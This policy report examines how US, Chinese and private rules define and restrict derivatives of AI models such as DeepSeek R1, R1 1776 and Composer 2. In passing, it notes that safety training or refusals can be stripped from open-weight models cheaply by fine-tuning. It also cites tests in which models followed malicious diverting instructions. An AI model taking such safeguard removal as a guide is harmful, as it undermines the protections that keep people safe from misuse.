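# Sanctions on Derivatives of Restricted AI Models: Scope, Enforcement, Evasion and Proportionality

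## What a derivative of an AI model is and why some models are restricted

An AI model is a large file of numbers together with a program that uses them. Anyone who has the file can make another model from it, called a derivative. People often make derivatives for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a model onto a smaller computer or teaching it a specialty. Derivatives have recently become a legal problem because governments have begun to restrict particular models, most of them Chinese, and some of the rules also cover what other people have built from those models. In October 2026 the United States published an order that removes the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from civilian federal agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

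### Weights, and who holds them

Engineers call the numbers in the file weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight to improve the model's predictions. Nearly everything the finished model can do depends on these weights. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes and the cost of producing it at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison, which is why so many derivatives exist.

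The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use, through models that people use over the internet through an app or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another), to models whose weights anyone can download. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's computers, and the provider can log users' prompts and the model's answers, refuse requests, and change or withdraw the model at any time.

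Users run an open-weight model on their own machines, so they need not send their prompts to anyone else, and the developer cannot recall the model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a listing but not the copies that people have already made. If the developer later fixes a flaw, users do not have to install the fix. Most developers of open-weight models also withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders get the weights without the means to reproduce them.

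The same model is often available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. DeepSeek runs an app on servers in China, and it has also published weights that an American company can run in Virginia without DeepSeek knowing. Much of the argument over restrictions arises because people use one name for both.

### How people make one model from another

The simplest derivative is a copy. Someone can create a fork by downloading a model's weights and uploading them from another account, perhaps under a new name. This requires only bandwidth and disk space, and the fork keeps everything in the original, including its faults.

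Quantising takes little more work. It stores each weight at lower precision, and *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes the usual step as one from 16- or 32-bit numbers down to 8- or 4-bit integers. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits, which is small enough for a good workstation, and it usually runs faster as well. Some methods need only the weights themselves, while others tune the rounding on a small sample of data. The result is a slightly less exact copy of the original model. Some of its answers change because of the rounding, but quantising isn't meant to teach the model anything.

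Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, such as legal documents or a language that the original handled badly. The developer starts from finished weights, so the new model begins with everything the old one had learned. The effort required varies widely. At the low end, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. People can share these numbers as a separate file, which contains none of the base model's weights and is useless without them. Rule-makers have to decide whether such a file is itself a "derivative".

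Composer 2, a coding model from the US software company Cursor, is a heavily modified derivative. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built it. Cursor compared several candidates and chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It then trained Kimi further on a large body of data, mostly code. Next, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and the training strengthens whatever led to good solutions. Cursor also added some new layers, trained from scratch, to make the model answer faster.

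Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, but it is unclear how much of Kimi remains in it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. That would mean Cursor used roughly three times as much computing as Moonshot. The figure comes from Cursor itself, and computing is a crude measure of descent, because doing three quarters of the training anew does not make a model three quarters new. Cursor confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. It used the same base for the next version, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

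Merging needs no training at all. In the simplest case someone takes two fine-tunes of the same base and averages them, number by number:

w_new = a × w_A + (1 − a) × w_B

Here w_A and w_B are the weights at the same position in the two parents, and a is a fraction that the person merging them chooses. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that people can merge models on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, the chip that training normally requires, and with far less expertise than fine-tuning takes. The merge inherits something from each parent, in proportions that its maker sets and may never write down. A merge can have ten parents as easily as two, so "the model it came from" may not refer to any one model.

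Unlike all of these methods, distillation does not require a transfer of weights. The developer puts questions to a "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model on them. The student picks up whatever the answers reveal of the teacher's knowledge, habits and style. Companies routinely distil their own models; Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its smaller Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Distilling a competitor's model through a commercial API usually breaks the provider's terms of service. The most detailed public account of this comes from Anthropic, which attributed over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts to three Chinese companies.

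The teacher's answers can be cheap. Cursor sells the output of Composer 2.5 at $2.50 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a billion tokens would cost $2,500. Output from stronger teachers costs more. Training the student is the larger expense, because it still needs a full training process of its own. Toner stresses that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work but cannot copy a model wholesale.

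Last, a company can build a model into a product without changing the weights, which takes ordinary software engineering. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the jobs that American firms have given to Chinese open-weight models. The firm either runs the model itself or sends its customers' requests to the developer's servers. Customers see the firm's brand in both cases and usually can't tell which it is doing.

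Researchers who study how models are related tend to define derivatives by their weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by training, quantising or merging another model's weights, but not if it only shares an architecture or code with it. This definition works for a census, but it leaves out distillation and, read literally, unaltered copies under a new name, which are the case that most worries governments.

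### Why governments restrict a model

Officials have given at least five reasons, often several at once, and the reasons differ in how well they carry over to a derivative.

Most early restrictions were meant to keep data from reaching a foreign state. In February 2025 South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Texas, New York and Virginia acted at about the same time. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) quotes the Texas governor on "data-harvesting AI" and New York's on foreign surveillance and censorship. By July the Czech Republic had banned official use, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington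 think tank, listed Australia, Italy, Taiwan and the Netherlands among the governments with bans or similar warnings (FDD, 2025). The American order of 2026 is based on the same worry, that federal employees' prompts could become intelligence because DeepSeek's servers are in China and Chinese law gives the state wide access to company infrastructure.

This reason, the most familiar one for restricting a model, depends on where the model runs. An agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines does not send its prompts to DeepSeek. The reason therefore applies fully to the app and to any product that calls DeepSeek's servers, but hardly at all to a fine-tune running on an American computer.

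Another worry is that the model itself has hidden faults or a slant. The 2026 order raises the possibility of malware or other vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests models, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were less secure than American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that, in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task, and DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers on politically sensitive questions.

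Ordinary tests can find these weaknesses. The public case for planted faults that appear only under particular conditions is much weaker, and the order itself uses only the word "may" about them. Either kind of fault would be in the weights, so a derivative could plausibly inherit it, and experiments can check whether it does.

Dangerous capability has become a ground for action more recently. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead. Open-weight models have since become much better at breaking into computer systems. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Later in the year CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better still. The Decoder's *Open-weight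 models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found open models trailing the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

Developers build refusals into their models, but anyone with the weights can remove them through further training. According to a joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, this costs a few thousand dollars for the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Dangerous capability is still not a strong reason for a purchasing ban, because limiting what federal agencies may buy does not stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights. It is a better reason to control who may publish or supply a model, but only before the weights are released.

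Governments also object to how rivals have made their models. In April 2026 the White House accused mainly China-based actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies accept in the same advisory that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main cause of their progress.

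A model built by copying another can still be safe to use, so restricting it for copying is closer to a trade penalty than to a safety measure. Such a restriction also complicates the definition of a derivative, because if distillation produces one, the Chinese models allegedly made this way are themselves derivatives of American models.

The fifth reason is dependence on a foreign supplier. The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen add that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. The comparison only partly fits, because weights that a company has already downloaded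 keep working whatever the supplier decides. The company would still depend on the supplier for future versions, and switching to another model takes work. The chairmen say that replacing derivatives can take months.

### Too narrow and too wide

If a rule names only DeepSeek's model, anyone can download the weights, rename them and sell the identical model, and the rule no longer applies. The House Homeland Security Committee chairman and his colleague describe a model that can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". A derivative can also escape such a rule without anyone acting in bad faith. Nothing in Composer 2's name showed its connection to Kimi, so a buyer checking products against a list of forbidden names would have let it through.

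A rule that covered everything downstream would include the renamed copy and the 4-bit version, and few people would object to that. It would also include Composer 2, despite its large share of American training, and a merge in which the restricted model has a weight of one twentieth. If distillation counts, the rule would cover a small model whose training data included a few thousand of DeepSeek's answers. Models now learn from web pages that other models helped to write, so on the strictest reading hardly any developer could swear that its model was not a derivative. A phrase like "developed using" might even cover a payroll program that an engineer wrote with a restricted model's help, although the program contains no model. The reasons for the restriction get weaker with each of these steps, but finding and replacing the products takes no less work.

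Any workable rule has to fall somewhere between the two. Its drafters must decide where to draw the line and whether to base it on the weights, the outputs, the supplier or the particular hazard.

Enforcing the line between derivatives and other models also depends on whether anyone can establish a product's ancestry reliably enough to punish people for it. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a method for testing descent by examining models' weights, cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. It treats a false accusation as a worse error than a missed derivative. A company could lose a government contract over a false accusation.

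Even if an agency can remove a derivative, doing so may not be worth the cost. The agency may be removing a hidden fault, or it may be paying for months of work to replace a cheap tool that had nothing wrong with it.

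## Which rules already reach derivatives, and what they say

Few of the laws and orders against particular AI models contain the word "derivative". Most name a company and cover whatever that company developed. That works for an app, but it doesn't address models that one company trained and another trained further, such as R1 1776. The American search company Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025, after fine-tuning DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. Perplexity published the weights, so an agency could run R1 1776 on its own computers without any contact with DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek did most of the training. Whether the agency may do so depends on which rule applies to it.

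### The DeepSeek order

Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 probably has the widest wording now in force in the United States. The Secretary of Homeland Security issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets a few senior officials shut a supplier out of federal systems on the recommendation of an interagency council. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not publish it until 20 October, as Federal Register document 2026-21447.

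The order imposes two duties on agencies that differ in scope. According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the order at length, the purchasing ban covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, and extends to approved product lists and online government marketplaces. The removal duty covers all of that and also "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

Taken literally, the text allows an agency to buy R1 1776 but requires the agency to remove it immediately. DHS can hardly have meant that, and a cautious purchasing officer will apply the longer list to both purchases and removals. Still, a bidder that lost a contract because its product contained R1 1776 could point out that the purchasing ban doesn't mention third-party products.

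The order does not define "DeepSeek implementations". In ordinary software usage, an implementation is a working version of something, so DeepSeek's weights running on anyone's server would be one. On that reading, the order covers a renamed copy of R1, whether an agency classifies it as DeepSeek's own product or as a third party's product built on R1. It also covers R1 1776, because Perplexity made it by training R1, and a help-desk tool that passes customers' questions to R1, whether R1 runs on DeepSeek's servers or in an American data centre.

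Distillation is harder to classify. Suppose a company runs R1, collects 100,000 of its answers and trains its own small model on them. The rule's wording fits because the company used a DeepSeek implementation to develop its model, although the finished product contains none of DeepSeek's weights. If the company had taken the same answers from a public dataset, it could have built an identical product without ever running DeepSeek's model, and the wording would fit less well.

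An agency's lawyers might look to the order's stated risks for guidance. Besides the danger to federal employees' prompts, DHS warns that creating an account on a service hosted by DeepSeek gives the company personal information and may let it track users' devices, and that DeepSeek's iPhone app has several critical vulnerabilities. None of these risks applies when an agency runs R1 1776 on its own machine. The case for removing such products therefore depends only on the possibility of malware or other faults in the model itself, but the order's operative words are broad enough to cover these products anyway.

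The order applies only to civilian agencies and exempts their national security and compartmented intelligence systems. The Korea Times notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

An agency that wants to keep a product must ask for an exception in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order" and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. It is unclear from the notice when the 60 days began. If they began on 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order, but if they began on publication, it is 19 December.

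In the meantime, the order encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic, log more of it and flag anything unusual. Those measures could detect a product that sends prompts to DeepSeek's servers, but they would probably miss R1 1776 running inside an agency's network, because it can run without an outside connection.

### The Pentagon's ban

Congress had already legislated for the military in section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The section gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require that "covered artificial intelligence" be excluded and removed from the department's systems and devices. Contractors also may not use it to perform defence contracts.

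*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, defines covered AI as "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also covers AI from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has a stake of at least 20 percent. The text never mentions derivatives, fine-tunes or third-party products.

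"Successor" most naturally means DeepSeek's own next model, rather than any descendant of its models, because "developed by" governs both kinds of AI in the sentence. The word stops DeepSeek from escaping the ban by releasing R2 in place of R1, but it doesn't obviously cover a model that Perplexity made.

The statute clearly reaches a fork or quantised version of a DeepSeek model, because DeepSeek developed the weights, whatever name the copy carries. It also reaches a contractor's product that contains R1, at least when the contractor uses that product for defence work. A model that another company distilled from R1 falls outside the statute on any ordinary reading, since that company developed it and it contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

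It is unclear whether section 1532 covers R1 1776. One can argue that it does, because a contractor running the modified model is still using what DeepSeek developed. But when Congress banned Huawei and ZTE equipment in section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, it extended the ban to systems that use such equipment as a "substantial or essential component", and section 1532 has no such phrase. The narrower reading, which excludes R1 1776, seems somewhat stronger, though few contractors will want to test it.

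Basing the rule on the developer has an odd result. In January 2025 DeepSeek also published models it had made by training other companies' open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, on R1's answers. Section 1532 covers the Llama version because DeepSeek developed it, even though most of what is in the file came from Meta, an American company. Yet R1 1776, which began as DeepSeek's weights, may be lawful.

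Section 1532's definition of AI, borrowed from two earlier statutes, causes a further difficulty because it includes "techniques" as well as systems. DeepSeek has published several training techniques, including GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that other developers have adopted. Under a literal reading, any model trained with GRPO uses AI developed by DeepSeek, regardless of who trained it or which base model they used. The text allows this reading, although a court would very likely reject it as absurd.

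For other Chinese developers the statute does much less than summaries of it suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban that extends to systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The statute only requires the Secretary to "consider" issuing guidance against the AI of a "covered artificial intelligence company", where the Secretary finds that it poses a national security risk. A company can fall into this class in three ways:

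- It is on one of two US government lists, the Consolidated Screening List for trade or the Pentagon's list of companies tied to the Chinese military.
- It has its home in a covered nation.
- It is under foreign ownership, control or influence by a covered nation, and nothing has been done to mitigate this.

The contractor ban applies to these companies' models only if the Secretary issues the guidance. Moonshot AI belongs to the class because it is based in China, but without guidance, section 1532 does not stop a defence contractor from using Kimi or Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Kimi. Guidance against Moonshot would raise the same question for Composer 2 as DeepSeek's listing does for R1 1776.

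The Secretary can waive any of these prohibitions case by case for testing and evaluation, scientifically valid research, counterterrorism and other operations, or mission-critical functions. The Secretary must then take whatever steps seem necessary to limit the risk. The section sets no penalty, so a contractor that broke the ban would face whatever its contract and general procurement law provide.

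### Bans on the app

An older group of rules targets the DeepSeek app. The intelligence agencies' ban, which AGORA summarises, covers "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" on their national security systems. A Senate bill, described in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would ban the app across the executive branch, along with any successor that High Flyer or a company it owns develops or provides. It would give the White House budget office 60 days to write the removal standards.

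The Governor of Virginia's 2025 order, *EO 46*, is a little wider. It bars the DeepSeek app and "any other application developed by DeepSeek" from state-owned or leased equipment and from the state's wireless networks. Employees and contractors had until 12 February 2025 to delete any of these apps they already had.

All three treat DeepSeek as a program on a phone or a website, which made sense when the worry was data flowing to China. A weights file isn't an application in the usual sense. A Virginia agency that downloaded R1 and ran it with someone else's software could argue that it had installed no application of DeepSeek's, and the argument would be stronger with R1 1776. Another company's product that calls DeepSeek's servers also seems to fall outside the Virginia wording, since that company developed the application. Yet such a product sends data to China exactly as DeepSeek's app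 does, which is what worried the governor.

### A purchasing clause that defines open weights

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's shared purchasing, has come closer than anyone else in Washington to writing rules about components. It drafted a standard contract clause for AI three times in 2026, and each draft treated foreign models differently.

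The March draft was the strictest. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, it flatly prohibited AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled, including foreign open-source models. It would have barred a fork of R1, R1 1776, and any product containing either. Because the draft applied to every foreign country, it would also have barred a fine-tune of a French model.

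In June GSA replaced the prohibition with a duty to "maximize the use of" models that meet certain criteria (Holland & Knight, 2026). A US-incorporated entity subject to US law should develop, manage and operate the model. No foreign government should be able to compel disclosure of US government data. The "core model" may not come from an entity under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government. The draft dealt separately with "incidental" foreign components, such as open-source ones.

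The distinction between core and incidental is the nearest thing in these documents to a test for derivatives. A small Chinese open-source tool that splits text into tokens could pass as incidental, but the base model of a fine-tune probably could not, because the fine-tune gets most of its abilities from the base model. R1 1776 would therefore probably have failed the core-model criterion, even though an American company fine-tuned it. But a duty to maximise the use of qualifying models is weaker than a ban, so a contractor with a good reason might still have supplied R1 1776.

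The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, the day before DHS published its order. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, reports that it applies where the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. Three of its new definitions concern models and components that are open to the public:

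- An "Open-Weight Model" has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public.
- A "Fully Open Model" also has its code and its training, validation and testing data open to inspection.
- An "Open-LLM Component" is free and open-source software that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute.

R1, Kimi and R1 1776 are all open-weight models in this sense. GSA treats the categories differently. A prime contractor must pass most of the clause down to subcontractors that work on the model, but not the terms on the origin, ownership or foreign control of open-LLM components and fully open models. Wiley does not mention open-weight models in its account of that exemption. If the omission is deliberate, those terms would apply to a subcontractor using an open-weight Chinese base model but not to one using a fully open model. A developer could still argue that weights under a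 permissive licence are an open-LLM component, but that definition also requires the component to be available as source code, and nobody has settled what counts as source code for weights.

GSA issued the clause as a deviation from the acquisition rules, and a formal rulemaking has to follow, so the definitions may change again.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would go further than the rules in force, though mostly by adding suppliers or penalties and not by saying more about descent.

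Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the earliest and harshest of them in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's app topped the American download charts. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which remains a proposal, would prohibit the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China. Its penalties come from export control law, under which a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

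Under Hawley's bill the illegal act is importing the technology. Downloading R1 from a Chinese server would presumably count, as would downloading a fork of it. Perplexity would have broken the law by downloading the base model, but a customer who later bought R1 1776 from Perplexity would have imported nothing. A company that already had a copy of R1 when the ban began could keep making derivatives from it indefinitely. The bill is less clear on importing a fine-tune that a Singaporean firm made from Chinese weights, because the firm developed it in Singapore but the "intellectual property" in it is arguably Chinese.

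The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would create a list of AI produced or developed by foreign adversaries. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommended the DeepSeek order, would compile the list, and agencies would have to exclude and remove the AI on it, with exceptions for purposes such as research. A list suits derivatives better than a general definition in one respect, because the council could add R1 1776 by name, but the council could not keep up with Hugging Face, where anyone can upload another fine-tune in minutes.

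Representative Bill Huizenga's bill of 2026 would impose sanctions on companies that distil American models. It concerns descent in the opposite direction, with the protected model as the ancestor and the suspect model as the student. The sanctions would punish a company for distilling a competitor's model, even if the student model were safe to use. It is unclear how far they would affect people who build on the student. A firm that pays a sanctioned developer for access is plainly dealing with that developer, but it's less clear that a firm that only downloads free weights from Hugging Face is doing so.

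Congress could most easily amend section 1532 through the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) both came out of committee on 15 June 2026. Adding "or any product that uses it as a substantial or essential component" to section 1532 would settle most of the doubt about whether the section covers R1 1776.

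### China's draft export controls

China has begun to regulate the export of the same models. On 16 October 2026, four days before DHS published its order, China's commerce and science ministries released a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) counts 14 additions to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part. Of these 40 entries, 23 concern AI. The article reports that the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country.

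The draft applies to technologies, not named developers. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), its list of prohibited exports would include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and those of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment of a model that contains restricted technology, but not access through an API.

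The word "contains" covers derivatives more clearly than "developed by" does. If a Chinese laboratory trained a base model on sensitive state data and a second Chinese firm fine-tuned it for shipping companies, the fine-tuned model would still contain the base, and the second firm would need to consider the controls before deploying it in Rotterdam. A student model is again a less clear case, because it has none of the teacher's weights but might incorporate a restricted training method.

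The draft would do little about derivatives made outside China. An American firm fine-tuning weights it downloaded last year isn't exporting anything from China, and Beijing has no practical way to get the weights back. But Beijing can stop the supply of new base models if it decides that an open release is an export of restricted technology. That would eventually matter more to American companies than any of the wording discussed so far.

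EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes the draft as distinguishing between transferring technology and providing access to it. The Chinese ministries would control the model itself and leave the hosted service alone, whereas DHS's stated concerns are mainly about the hosted service, because it sends prompts to China. Since the draft exempts API access, foreign companies could also keep collecting a Chinese model's answers for distillation, whatever the controls on its weights.

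The new entries are still proposals. Advance registration for some technology transfers has been in force since 16 October.

### Licences that follow the model

The most exact definitions of a derivative are in private licences. A developer who publishes weights can attach conditions, and many licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass those conditions on.

DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model of December 2024, for example, counts as a derivative any modification of the model, any work based on it, and any model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from V3's weights or outputs. It expressly includes training on synthetic data that V3 generated. The definition therefore covers forks, fine-tunes and distillation, whereas the later American order names DeepSeek without defining what counts as derived from it. The licence prohibits military use of V3 and its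 derivatives. For R1, a month later, DeepSeek switched to the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, and stated that users may distil the model. Perplexity therefore had almost no obligations to DeepSeek when it made R1 1776.

Other developers use licences mainly to get credit. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who uses the model or its outputs to improve another model, and then distributes the result, to begin the new model's name with "Llama". The licences for later Llama versions kept this condition. DeepSeek called the largest of its Llama-based models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which includes "Llama" but doesn't begin with it. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, a predecessor of the model that Cursor used, also covers derivative works. It requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue,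 to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

These terms bind only someone who has accepted them, usually by downloading the weights. A company that trains on a public dataset of V3's answers may never have seen the licence, and DeepSeek would struggle to enforce it against that company. Enforcement is also left to the developer, who can end the licence or sue, and many developers never do either.

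The table compares the instruments. The DHS order and the V3 licence have the widest language on derivatives, but they lead to removal or a civil claim. The bill that includes prison terms does not specifically address models made from other models.

| Instrument and status | Trigger | Words that bear on derivatives | Penalty or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order 2026-01, in force | Product of DeepSeek or an affiliate | Removal duty adds third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | Exclusion from purchasing; removal |
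| Section 1532, in force | AI that DeepSeek or High Flyer developed; other companies only if the Secretary issues guidance | "Successor" AI; nothing on fine-tunes or products | Exclusion, removal and a contractor ban; no penalty stated |
| Virginia's order, in force since 2025 | Application that DeepSeek developed | None | Deletion from state devices |
| GSA clause, in force since 19 October 2026 | Language model handling government data | Defines open-weight models and open components; has terms on their origin | Duties under the contract |
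| Hawley's bill, proposed | Import of AI technology from China | "Intellectual property" might stretch to them | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| No Adversarial AI Act, proposed | AI on a council's list | Depends on what the council lists | Exclusion and removal |
| Huizenga's bill, proposed | Distilling American models | Targets the company that distils | Sanctions |
| China's export catalogue, draft | Restricted technology leaving China | Models that contain restricted technology; API access exempt | Export ban or licence requirement |
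| DeepSeek V3 licence, a private contract | Use or distribution of the model | Modifications, works based on the model, and distillation | Loss of the licence; civil suit |

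## Deciding how far down a lineage a rule extends

Drafters can use five tests to decide what counts as a derivative: who developed the model, whether its weights descend from the restricted model's, how much training someone added, whether it learned from the restricted model's outputs, and whether a product contains the restricted model. Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for several of these tests, mostly in laws about who must do safety work on very large models. The bans on DeepSeek have no comparable thresholds, so those laws are the best available guide to how one would work.

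### Who developed the model

A test based on who developed the model is the easiest to apply, because an agency needs only the developer's name. The Pentagon's ban uses this test, so it covers DeepSeek's Llama-based models but probably not R1 1776, Perplexity's modified version of DeepSeek's R1.

When two companies have worked on the same model, a rule has to define whose work counts as development. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, defined the developer as whoever performs the initial training or fine-tunes the model with more than a set amount of computing (text in AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). A company that fine-tuned another company's model would therefore have become a second developer only if it exceeded that amount.

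The European Union has a similar problem deciding who counts as a model's "provider", the company that owes the duties in its AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to its own model after the first big training run as part of the same model. If DeepSeek retrained R1 to answer political questions, the result would still be R1, but if Perplexity did the same training, the result might be a new model with a new provider. When a customer fine-tunes a model through its developer's API and never holds the weights, the Commission suggests looking at who controls them.

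A company can also be the provider of a model it paid someone else to build, if it puts the model on the market under its own name. That makes sense for assigning duties, but it would be a bad way to define a restricted model, because a model that DeepSeek trained for a client would count as the client's if the client marketed it under its own name. The Pentagon's phrase "developed by" avoids this problem.

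### Whether the weights descend from the restricted model's

A descent test covers forks, quantised copies, fine-tunes and merges, regardless of who made them. It misses distilled models, because distillation transfers no weights. To apply the test, the agency needs to know a model's lineage, which is harder to find out than its name.

A model still descends from the original no matter how many times or how heavily it has been modified. A fine-tune of a fine-tune of R1 descends from R1, and Composer 2 descends from Kimi just as a renamed copy does. The number of generations is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, which is a problem for any rule that stops after a fixed number. Someone could produce ten generations in an afternoon by adjusting a few weights each time, while Cursor made extensive changes to Kimi in the single generation that produced Composer 2.

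It seems most sensible to treat a separate LoRA file and its base model together as a fine-tune, and not to treat the file alone as a derivative.

### How much training someone added

A drafter who wants descent to end somewhere can measure the later training. Engineers count training in arithmetic operations, and for many language models they estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weight should change.

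The Commission gives this formula for dense models, in which every weight works on every token. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, isn't dense. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay submitted to the forum LessWrong, V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active weights as N:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

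Using all 671 billion weights instead would give about 6 × 10^25, or 18 times as much. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", so the choice of N determines whether V3 exceeds that threshold. The active count is better here because it reflects the work the computers actually did.

Suppose a company fine-tunes V3 on one billion tokens, which is a fairly large fine-tune. N is the same for both rounds of training and cancels out, so this adds 1 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion, or about 0.007%, of the original computing.

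Under the European Commission's threshold, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that would take about 4.9 trillion tokens. The Commission chose this level because it expects that much training to change a model significantly. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers will cross the threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

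R1 1776 falls far below the Commission's threshold. Perplexity described the training set as about 40,000 prompts. Even at 5,000 tokens per example, the total would be 200 million tokens, or about 0.001% of the number used to train V3. Cursor says that for Composer 2 it added about three times the computing originally used to train Kimi, which is nine times the threshold.

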